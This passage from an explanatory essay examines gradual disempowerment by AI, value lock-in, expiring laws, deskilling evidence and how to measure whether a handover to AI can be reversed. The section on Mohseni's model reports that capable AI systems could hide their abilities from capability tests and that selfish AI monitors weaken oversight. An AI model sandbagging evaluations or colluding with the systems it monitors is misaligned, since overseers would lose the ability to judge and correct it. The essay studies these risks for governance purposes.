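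There may also be nobody who has wronged the people who lose control. *Freedom's values* argues that someone who values freedom as a matter of what people owe each other has reason to count only obstacles created by other humans as limits on freedom. On that account, a swimmer too weak to cross a lake is still free to cross it, as long as nobody would stop them. In gradual disempowerment, thousands of firms and ministries each replace a few people with AI, and none of them sets out to end self-government. It isn't obvious whether the resulting loss of control is more like the swimmer's weakness or like someone holding the swimmer back.

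One answer is that humans make all these replacements and share responsibility for the result, as drivers do for the smog over a city. This is plausible if they could have foreseen the result and agreed to avoid it. Another is that some AI systems may themselves be agents that can wrong people. If neither answer works, people can lose control without anyone having wronged them. The harm would then have to lie in how their lives go, and option value explains much more of that kind of harm.

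### Control over others

Chin and colleagues report that Nyholm challenged the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. Nyholm argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't, and that slavery is the clearest example. Some forms of control over AI may therefore not be good either. Vacek replied a year later that people should want limited but considerable control over AI.

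This caution matters for the current-control definition because people can use their control to dominate others. A majority that steers its country effectively may use its power to oppress a minority, and it has no right to complain if it loses that power. Bales similarly remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. The argument from self-government supports only people's control over the affairs they share, where they all have a say.

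The argument also doesn't entitle people to command every AI system. Chin and colleagues think people might stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. If some AI systems turned out to have interests that deserved respect, people could let those systems run their own affairs, as neighbouring countries let each other do, as long as people could still run human affairs.

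## The view that the harm is a future fixed too early

People who fully control their own affairs can still settle questions that later generations would want to reopen. Suppose the country with the AI-run welfare law holds a fair referendum, and a large majority decides that only relatives may ever count as carers. At the voters' request, the AI systems enforce the rule and refuse all later amendments. Nobody has taken control away from these voters. But on a third view of why losing the ability to steer would be harmful, the referendum does the same kind of harm as a takeover by machines, because it fixes part of the society's future before people know enough to choose well.

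*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives an example of such a mistake. If the designers of a governing AI system in 2026 gave no weight to the interests of conscious machines, and people came to see those interests as crucial by 2050, the system might be too entrenched to change.

This view is close to Bostrom's argument for keeping options open, but its objection applies whoever closes them, and only if they do so too early. Someone who holds this view might not mind if people fixed the definition of a carer after a century of open debate, whereas someone who values present control in itself would say that the next generation had still lost control over the definition.

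### Defining lock-in

MacAskill discusses this danger at length in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He prefers the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can.) On their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a given moment if people were notably uncertain before it about how that feature would turn out in the long run, and are much less uncertain after it because far fewer outcomes still have a real chance.

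The feature doesn't have to stay the same after that moment. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, that country's system of government might later change a great deal, but it would still matter in the long run which country had won. *What is Lock-In?* quotes a rival definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill objects that such definitions can include too much, because a free and happy society that lasted thousands of years would count as locked in if described loosely enough.

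Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition also has difficulties. It draws no sharp line between large and small falls in uncertainty. Uncertainty also falls when people merely learn something. Astronomers who discover a comet heading for Earth become surer about the future, but their discovery doesn't fix that future. An account of harm has to count only events that change what will happen.

### Rulers who could change course but never will

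MacAskill thinks that defining lock-in as a state society cannot leave misses some of the most important cases. For example, a powerful group might keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely, although its members could change their minds at any time. He therefore treats persistent path-dependence as the central idea. It covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

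The difference between *cannot* and *will not* is a problem for any definition of misalignment based on irreversibility. A dictatorship looks easy to reverse if the dictator could restore elections with a signature, even if the dictator never will. A supporter of such a definition can answer that steering capacity belongs to the people, who can't realistically regain it while the dictator refuses.

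That answer doesn't work when people are unwilling. Suppose a regime has chosen the values of each new generation so that everyone approves of the regime. The citizens could easily vote it out, but none of them ever will. If the definition covers only what people cannot do, this society counts as fully reversible. Extending the definition to what people will never do makes it too broad, because voters in a contented democracy will almost certainly never bring back absolute monarchy, and they haven't lost control.

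A better test may be whether people would change course if they had good reason to. The contented democrats probably would if they discovered that their government was letting people starve, while citizens designed to approve of their regime would not, whatever they discovered. But someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and the regime's citizens will say that none has come up.

### How a future could become fixed

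Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and most have failed. MacAskill expects this to change because new technology could give people more lasting control over the future and remove many of the shocks that used to upset rulers' plans.

In the past, officials could reinterpret the rules they inherited. A dominant government that wanted its constitution to last could train an AI system to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the system's goal. It could then put the system in charge of AI police and soldiers, and store copies in many places in case someone destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check whether they had drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same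 way, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would uphold it.

Death also limits how long anyone stays in power. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have lived on and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Medicine that ended ageing would also let rulers stay in power, but it would not let them copy themselves.

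Values also change because children seldom inherit their parents' values exactly. But MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their values. A dictator who designed the population would not need to spy on it, because nobody would rebel. Values could also stop changing in a free society. According to a saying based on the physicist Max Planck's views, science advances one funeral at a time, as younger researchers replace older ones. If moral progress also depends on new generations replacing old ones, it might end once people could give all their successors their own moral views. People might also edit their own minds, for instance to make their religious faith unshakeable.

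Competition between countries forces them to change, so a world government or a single dominant country could last longer than earlier regimes. A world dictator might still choose to reflect or to give up power, but would never have to listen to an opposing view. New inventions would also stop disrupting the existing order if a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could.

The distribution of power can also become fixed without power being concentrated. If defending territory is much easier than attacking it, weak states can hold out against strong ones, and whoever claims land first can keep it. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks the distances between stars would probably give them a lasting one. Defenders could see an attack coming long in advance and surround their star system with dust, which is devastating to anything travelling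 near the speed of light. He adds that fixed borders would not be enough for lock-in, because ideas could still spread across them.

Several of these mechanisms work best when AI does exactly what its owner wants, so making individual systems more obedient could make it easier to lock in a whole society's future.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Rulers could come to hold power indefinitely even if they have no way to guarantee this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people would live indefinitely once medicine extended their lives faster than they aged.

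Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each one. It would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which would total 10,230 years.

Even this regime would eventually fall, because a 10% risk that recurs forever becomes a certainty. A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of collapse falls faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is its age in years. Suppose a regime faces a 10% yearly risk in its tenth year. If the risk then falls in proportion to 1/*t*, the regime has a 1% chance of reaching its thousandth year, and its chance of lasting longer keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*², the regime has about a 37% chance of reaching its thousandth year, and almost the same chance of lasting forever.

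The process may also start long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has preserved them, in modified form, for more than two centuries. MacAskill thinks the founders may have shaped the very long-term future if the country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first and founds AI-enforced institutions on those values.

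### How much may be settled this century

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. MacAskill presents the estimate as a personal judgement, not the output of a model. When variance falls by a third, the standard deviation, which measures how far futures typically lie from the average, falls by only about 18%, so on this estimate much would still be undecided in 2100.

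In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. They argue against Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control.

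Their formula divides the effect of an action into two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* is the value of the future when people avoid it, then:

change in expected value = (change in *P* × old *K*) + (new *P* × change in *K*)

If the future without a world government is worth 100, this gives (0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4. Bostrom's rule favours the world government even though it makes the future worse on average. The 5% loss is an assumption, and anyone who puts the loss below 1% should accept the world government. The example still shows that a permanent change can do great harm without coming close to a catastrophe.

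### Feedback between language models and their users

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn from the reinforced beliefs. They study this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imprecise measurements and tells the adviser what they believe. The adviser combines these beliefs and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the adviser, so they count their own evidence twice. Whether this leads them to a wrong estimate depends on *N*, the number of people plus the adviser, on λ₁, the adviser's trust in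 each person, and on λ₂, each person's trust in the adviser.

The group settles on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1, it is certain not to, and in numerical tests it became confident of a false answer. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to exceed this limit. A trust level of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to place less trust in each member of a larger group. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people, both of which could keep the group closer to the truth.

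In the simulation, a small language model played both 100 people and the adviser they consulted on four controversial questions, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. Opinions on all four questions converged near one extreme. On one question, a group that had started in two camps was almost unanimous after 200 rounds. Real people may be harder to sway, since *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that humans change their beliefs less than language models do.

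The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were in users' own messages across 837,989 conversations. Over a year, 167,062 people had these conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations older than today's models. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. By the study's main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

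A drop in variety is also not yet lock-in. These users could have changed their minds the next day, and nobody tested whether contrary evidence would persuade them.

Handing decisions to AI may reduce variety more directly. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that people's choices became less distinctive and less varied when AI agents made them, although domain-specific agents generally preserved more of the differences between people. Keeping humans involved may help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced diversity and creativity better. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of such feedback on human behaviour "genuinely unknown", which fairly describes the evidence so far.

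### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that anyone could fix values permanently. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reviews MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which made an earlier version of the argument. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't die of old age, but it also changes and decays. Immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world either, because immortal beings could keep competing with each other. Hanson thinks the argument depends on a single AI system quickly outgrowing everyone else combined, and finds that unlikely. Even a power that ruled Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

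MacAskill's 2025 essay answers some of this. Firms drift partly because new people join them and reinterpret their aims, whereas a government could compare its AI with a stored original. A lasting advantage for defenders could also freeze the distribution of power without a single ruler. But the stored original might have no clear answer to a question its makers never imagined, so some drift seems hard to avoid. The limit of a billion years makes little practical difference to anyone living before then. Some people who take lock-in seriously also admit the case for it is incomplete. *Weak point in “most important century”* describes its author's main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

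Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedies could cause the problem they are meant to prevent. The book proposes a "long reflection", possibly lasting centuries, in which people debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. It also suggests rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. A central power strong enough to enforce these measures could itself freeze values. MacAskill's book acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

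Competition can also fix values, by favouring whichever ones spread best, so leaving everything to competition is not a safe alternative. Hanson accepts that this may happen in the long run, but expects it to happen much faster if central bodies regulate the competition. Neither Hanson nor MacAskill has strong evidence about how quickly values would become fixed. MacAskill's more recent proposals, which spread power among several countries or companies, reduce the danger Hanson describes but make a long reflection harder to enforce.

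### When closing an option is good

Lock-in isn't always harmful. Permanently abolishing slavery, for example, would take nothing worth having from later generations, and hardly anyone wants slavery to remain an option for future majorities. Permanent abolition would still count as lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, which doesn't depend on whether the settled outcome is good.

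Slavery closed off nearly every option for enslaved people and kept them out of collective decisions. Abolishing it permanently limits what a majority can do, but it lets more people take part in those decisions. The same argument supports entrenching the rights to vote, criticise the government and organise an opposition. A majority that abolished these rights could prevent a later majority from restoring them.

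Confidence in a moral view is a weaker reason to make it permanent than to act on it. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If enough had, constitutional entrenchment, which can protect basic rights, would have protected slavery. People who want to entrench a rule therefore have reason to ask whether later generations living under it could discover that it was wrong and do something about it.

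It can be worth making a treaty permanent so that other countries can rely on it. MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone if the United States promised to share the benefits and respect China's sovereignty. Both could gain, since 80% of an enormous pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. But China would have little reason to accept a promise that the next president could revoke. A treaty that binds both sides more firmly is therefore more useful, but it is also harder to correct if its terms turn out to be a mistake.

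*Beyond Existential Risk* ends with the advice to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". Its suggestions for improving them include encouraging moral debate beforehand and putting humble, responsible people in charge of designing the institutions. This is sensible, but people who are unsure of their aims would struggle to judge which lock-ins are negative and who counts as responsible, just as they would struggle to choose which options to preserve.

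### Laws that expire

One compromise is to make major commitments explicitly temporary, through the expiring laws MacAskill proposes. These could lapse after, for example, 20 years, or once a certain amount of computation has been done, to account for AI speeding up social change. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal in a letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

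A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. After five years its members started to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. So a country may prefer a temporary agreement if it fears a bad deal, though it will want a permanent one if it fears betrayal.

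A law with an expiry date lapses unless enough people support renewing it, while a permanent law stays in force until enough people want to repeal it. Expiry dates therefore help a society that could change course but never gets round to it. They help much less if people have come to approve of whatever they already have, because they will renew each law every time.

The benefit of expiry also depends on how well people can tell good laws from bad ones. Suppose they renew good laws 95% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. After five renewals, which would take a century, about 77% of the good laws and 3% of the bad ones remain. If they can't tell the difference and renew both kinds 90% of the time, about 59% of each remain.

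MacAskill thinks temporary commitments make most sense where people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space and the governance of projects to build AGI. Such commitments are less suitable for basic rights, since a right to vote that lapsed every 20 years would give its opponents a regular chance to end it. MacAskill also warns that countries could spend huge resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. Some steps may be hard to undo even if they are legally temporary. If a country gave millions of AI systems the vote for a 20-year trial, for example, those systems could vote on whether to extend it.

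Rulers can also get around expiry dates by extending their power step by step. Leaders with a ten-year mandate can use that time to appoint the judges, train the AI systems and influence the voters who will decide on renewal. The deadline restrains them only if someone else can still enforce it.

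## When does a loss of steering become irreversible, and can anyone tell in time?

An expiry date on a handover to AI helps only if people can still take the work back when the date arrives. We can apply the current-control definition by looking at what people in a society can do today, but to apply the irreversibility-based definition, we also have to forecast whether they could regain control after losing it. That forecast is useful as a warning only if we make it before the society passes the point of no return.

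### How a handover hardens

On the day the imagined country hands its welfare law to AI, it still has 10,000 caseworkers, records that people can read and a government funded mainly by taxes on wages. If the system fails, officials can switch it off and return to the old procedures within weeks.

Rebuilding the staff becomes harder as skills fade. Suppose the ministry stops hiring, and a tenth of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. About 3,500 are left after ten years, 1,200 after twenty and 400 after thirty. If each caseworker can train three others in two years, and the new ones can then train more, getting back to 10,000 would take two years if rebuilding started after ten years, four after twenty and six after thirty. The recovery time grows slowly for decades, so someone who watched only that would see little cause for alarm until the last people who could teach the work had retired.

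Skills can start to decline before the AI works well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals invest less in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, which makes the switch to AI more likely and more necessary. AI could also slow the decline by teaching welfare law to anyone who wanted to learn it, although the students would then depend on AI for the knowledge they needed to check its work.

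Meanwhile, other ways of doing the work disappear. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, explains that when an organisation leaves a cloud provider, its staff may have to rewrite software, transfer large datasets, replace the services that verify users' identities, rebuild customised models and learn a new system. A government can therefore keep full legal authority over a service and still be unable to change supplier without interrupting it.

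Competition then puts anyone who goes back at a disadvantage. A bank that returns to human loan officers has to pay them immediately, while its rivals keep their lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem with laws that limit AI, because the more a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it. If only some countries adopt such laws, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

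All this makes reversal harder, but a government could still do it if its citizens pushed hard enough. Citizens would have the least power to push when reversal was hardest, because they lose much of their leverage once the government no longer needs them, and an AI-run police force might also predict a protest and break it up before it grew.

### Whether one part of society can rescue another

People who have lost their power as workers might still use their votes to win it back, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can be harmful as well as helpful. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise use those profits to persuade legislators and the public to let it replace more.

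Attempts at repair may also just move the weakness elsewhere, as when households come to depend on a state that pays them an income. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI-generated media, the state gains power over what they hear, including what they hear about the state. If voters get more direct power over laws instead, anyone who can manipulate voters gains more power over the laws.

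These examples show only that rescue can fail. The same connections could also spread a recovery, for instance if a labour movement won an election and the new government then limited what companies could spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think this is unlikely because the incentive to replace people operates in the economy, the state and culture at the same time, so none of them stays strong enough to repair the others. That is plausible if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, but much less so if some essential work still needs people.

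*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or status often organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. The paper predicts that such conflicts will split the future into different paths or even reverse the trend, and that countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. These different speeds matter for recovery, because a country that kept its caseworkers could send some to train new ones in a country that had lost them.

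The historical examples are only mildly reassuring. The paper concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts. It also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. Resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that a society's disempowerment will go smoothly, but it probably works best early, while the people resisting can still withhold something others need.

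### Doctors' skills with and without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

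The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues concluded continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection.

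Procedures were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences in patients or season could explain part of the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A later trial in Norway tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

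| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people practise without AI again.

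But the Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Every doctor in the trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it doesn't show how well doctors who had used AI from their first day of training would cope without it. Their position would be closer to that of a society trying to take work back after thirty years.

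### A company that went back and companies that wouldn't

The Swedish payments company Klarna handed much of its customer service to AI and partly reversed the change within about a year. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the AI assistant.

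Klarna could go back to hiring people for customer service fairly easily because plenty of people still knew how to do the work, and the managers who saw the problem had the authority to fix it. If every company had switched to AI twenty years earlier, Klarna would have had far fewer experienced people to hire.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) prove that once AI becomes strictly cheaper than a human worker for a task, an organisation that minimises costs never returns the task to that worker. Their measure of cost includes the risk of errors, legal trouble and a damaged reputation. They assume that human costs stay fixed, AI costs never rise, switching costs are negligible and no law or other constraint requires human staff.

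Banerjee and colleagues call this the "irreversibility of automation", but add that it isn't absolute. Under their assumptions, the organisation could bring people back tomorrow at almost no cost, but it never has a reason to. Klarna's case falls outside these assumptions, because poor quality made AI more costly than its managers had expected. A legislature could also change the outcome by requiring some human staff.

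The result is still worrying for society, because no company's costs include the country's shrinking supply of people who could do the work. Companies could therefore keep choosing not to reverse course until doing so was no longer easy.

### Countries that recovered from autocracy

Political history gives more reason for hope. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) examines slides towards autocracy since 1900, using data from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world. It finds that 52% of these slides turned into a move back towards democracy, as did 73% of those in the last thirty years. In 90% of the reversals, democracy returned to its earlier level or exceeded it.

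These figures are a strong reason to doubt that countries usually lose political control for good, but a weaker guide to countries run largely by AI, because every government in the data still needed its people. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the later democratisation of South Korea and Taiwan partly to the education and legal rights that their autocratic governments had to provide.

Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of the reversals would have failed if rulers had not needed their people. The recovery rate would then fall from 52% to 13%. Nobody knows the real share, but researchers could roughly estimate it by comparing recoveries in states funded by oil with those in states funded by taxes. Because oil states still need soldiers and officials, the comparison would probably understate the effect of AI.

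### Two models of lost leverage

Two papers from November 2026 model what might happen as AI comes to need people less. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats people and AI as two parties that divide a stock of resources. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. It will then leave them better off than they were before AI only if they have enough leverage:

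*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here *x* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output it could still produce without human labour and institutions, so it would lose 1 − θ without them. The term γ is the fraction of the AI's output that people could destroy if bargaining failed.

If people need 20% of the resources and the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, both sides can gain from a deal. If the AI would lose only 15%, both can gain only if people can also impose further losses of more than 5%. Even then, an AI with much stronger bargaining power may offer people less than they need.

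The leverage also belongs only to people who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. If a few companies make all the chips, they may do well for a long time after everybody else has lost their influence, but leverage held by such a small group does not let a society steer collectively.

Mohseni's model contains a point of no return. AI systems that keep more resources spread faster, so systems that share with people survive only if something penalises the rest. Suppose the sharing systems give 20% of their resources to people, and AI monitors would take away half of what a selfish system holds if all the monitors were honest. As selfish systems spread, more of the monitors are selfish too, so the expected penalty falls. Selfish systems die out if they make up less than 60% of the total and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the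 group they monitor.

Even if people can halt the transition in time, they may not know when to. In the model, if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, highly capable systems do best by hiding their ability, whatever their goals. This holds as long as hiding does not disadvantage them too much and such systems are not too common. People would then learn nothing from capability tests when they most needed the information. Mohseni suggests also monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI depends on still requires humans, which an AI system could probably hide less easily.

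The other model, from Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), applies natural selection to families of AI systems that compete to multiply. Some systems spend resources on helping people, and others spend everything on copying themselves. Natural selection can favour helpfulness even though it leaves fewer resources for copying. Systems that share the same software can all fail at once, and helpfulness works like insurance if people then choose to restore the helpful ones.

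Natural selection favours helpful AI only if people can tell which systems are helpful and AI needs people to restore it. If people's accuracy falls below a threshold, or AI's capacity for self-repair rises above one, selection favours no helpfulness at all. Both conditions can erode. AI systems may learn to repair themselves, or become so numerous that human help makes little difference to any of them. People may stop checking the systems, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits whether or not they check. Temporary rules can force AI to be helpful, but the helpfulness fades after the rules end unless something else rewards it.

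Lo and Zhao also find that, under their assumptions, AI that cannot restore itself cannot wipe out humanity, because it depends on humans and would weaken as their population shrank.

In both models, people lose influence when AI no longer needs them. But both models assume this, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is true. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AI will be more independent and harder to hurt, and neither model predicts when that would happen. Both mainly track human welfare or survival, so people could lose their steering capacity long before the results showed any harm.

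### What to measure

People can miss a point of no return because they are watching the wrong thing. Chin and colleagues list several ways this happens, including measurements that are too coarse and indicators that lag behind events. For example, the share of welfare claims paid on time can stay high for years while the ministry loses every employee who could process a claim by hand.

National statistics on AI have a similar gap. Tran compared the United States, China and France using indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. These widely used indicators covered resources such as research spending and infrastructure, but whether correction works and whether exit is feasible were "largely unmeasured". Tran selected the review's 72 sources by judgment rather than by an exhaustive search, so better measurements may exist elsewhere.

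Tran's two hypothetical hospitals show why correction and exit need separate measures. At one, a committee can order doctors to stop using an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. At the other, changing systems would be technically easy, but nobody with authority has to consider complaints about the current one. Neither hospital can reliably correct a mistake, and they need different remedies.

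Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. These figures would help show how much influence people had lost, but not how hard it would be to regain, which people can best find out by trying to regain it.

Research on software agents shows why a promise of reversibility is not enough. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exactly undoing an agent's action. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever wants to undo the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

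Waghmare and Sufi then tested several recovery methods. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. In another test, a documented undo method failed to restore everything because the software had been in the middle of merging two versions. These were small experiments on files and databases, but a ministry would face a similar problem. If it restored its welfare rules from twenty years earlier, it would disrupt households that had arranged their lives around the newer ones.

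A government could apply the same approach to its own services with measures like these:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore the work by hand | Give staff a random sample of cases and no AI | Claimants would run out of money before staff caught up |
| Switching cost | Price a complete move to another supplier or to human staff | The cost approaches the harm that switching would avert |
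| Rehearsed reversal | Run one region without AI for a month each year | Officials keep postponing it, or need the supplier's help |
| Supply of teachers | Count the people who can do the work and train others | Most will retire within ten years |
| Power to correct | Follow real complaints until something changes | The operator can block a change that voters want |

The evidence Tran would accept for a real alternative includes a tested migration, a funded plan for keeping the service running, and retained expertise. A list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave is weaker evidence. A rehearsal also helps staff keep the skills it tests, so it would be useful even if its results were hard to interpret.

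However, rehearsals can make a society look more recoverable than it is. One region can manage a month without AI by borrowing staff from its neighbours, but this would not work if the whole country stopped using AI at once. Officials who know the date can also prepare for it. Because the government cooperates in a rehearsal, success shows little about whether citizens could force a reversal that their government opposed.

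Nobody knows how bad these measures could get before recovery became unrealistic, and Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds as an open research question. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that repeated crises draw money and experts away from long-term work, until rebuilding an institution's abilities costs more than the institution is willing to spend. In its simulation, people reach this threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they can contest decisions and must give some attention to the most important problems. These dates are not a useful forecast, because they are not based on measurements of real institutions.

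### What would settle the dispute

Ordinary research could test some parts of the dispute. Researchers could take AI away for six months from doctors who have always worked with it and see whether they reach the standard of doctors trained without it. If they did, fading skills would seem much less likely to make a handover permanent. Political scientists could check whether slides towards autocracy still reverse as often in states that have automated most of their police and administration. A sharp fall in reversals would support Kulveit and colleagues, while a steady rate would suggest that people have sources of influence missing from their argument.

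To learn whether anyone can tell in time, people would have to make forecasts and check them. Before each rehearsal, a ministry could publish how long it expected the reversal to take and what it expected to pay. If these forecasts were usually about right, including for services that had relied on AI for many years, officials could tell that a handover was becoming hard to reverse while there was still time to act. If reversals regularly took five times as long as expected, a government should distrust its own assurances that it could always reverse a handover.

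The hardest question is whether a whole society could recover, and no experiment can answer it safely. If a society recovers, it had not passed its point of no return, but a society that has failed to recover for fifty years may still do so later. People will therefore have to rely on estimates of a society's chance of recovery, and two careful observers might put that chance at 20% and 60%. Supporters of the irreversibility-based definition must also decide how likely recovery has to be to count as realistic.

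## How the rival definitions judge the same cases

Anyone who writes a law or an emergency plan about losing control of AI has to decide how hard it must be to regain control before the loss counts. Governments and researchers have given very different answers, and Chin and colleagues observe that many of them never explain what control is.

### Definitions in use

Some definitions don't consider whether control can be recovered. In 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which an AI system is out of control if it acts against its instructions or goes beyond the scope its designers intended. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting around one of its safety rules is technically a loss of control, and quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date".

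The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a situation in which the human operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The only reversal this definition mentions is of the AI system itself. A ministry could reinstall last year's software in an afternoon, but that would not bring back the caseworkers it had lost.

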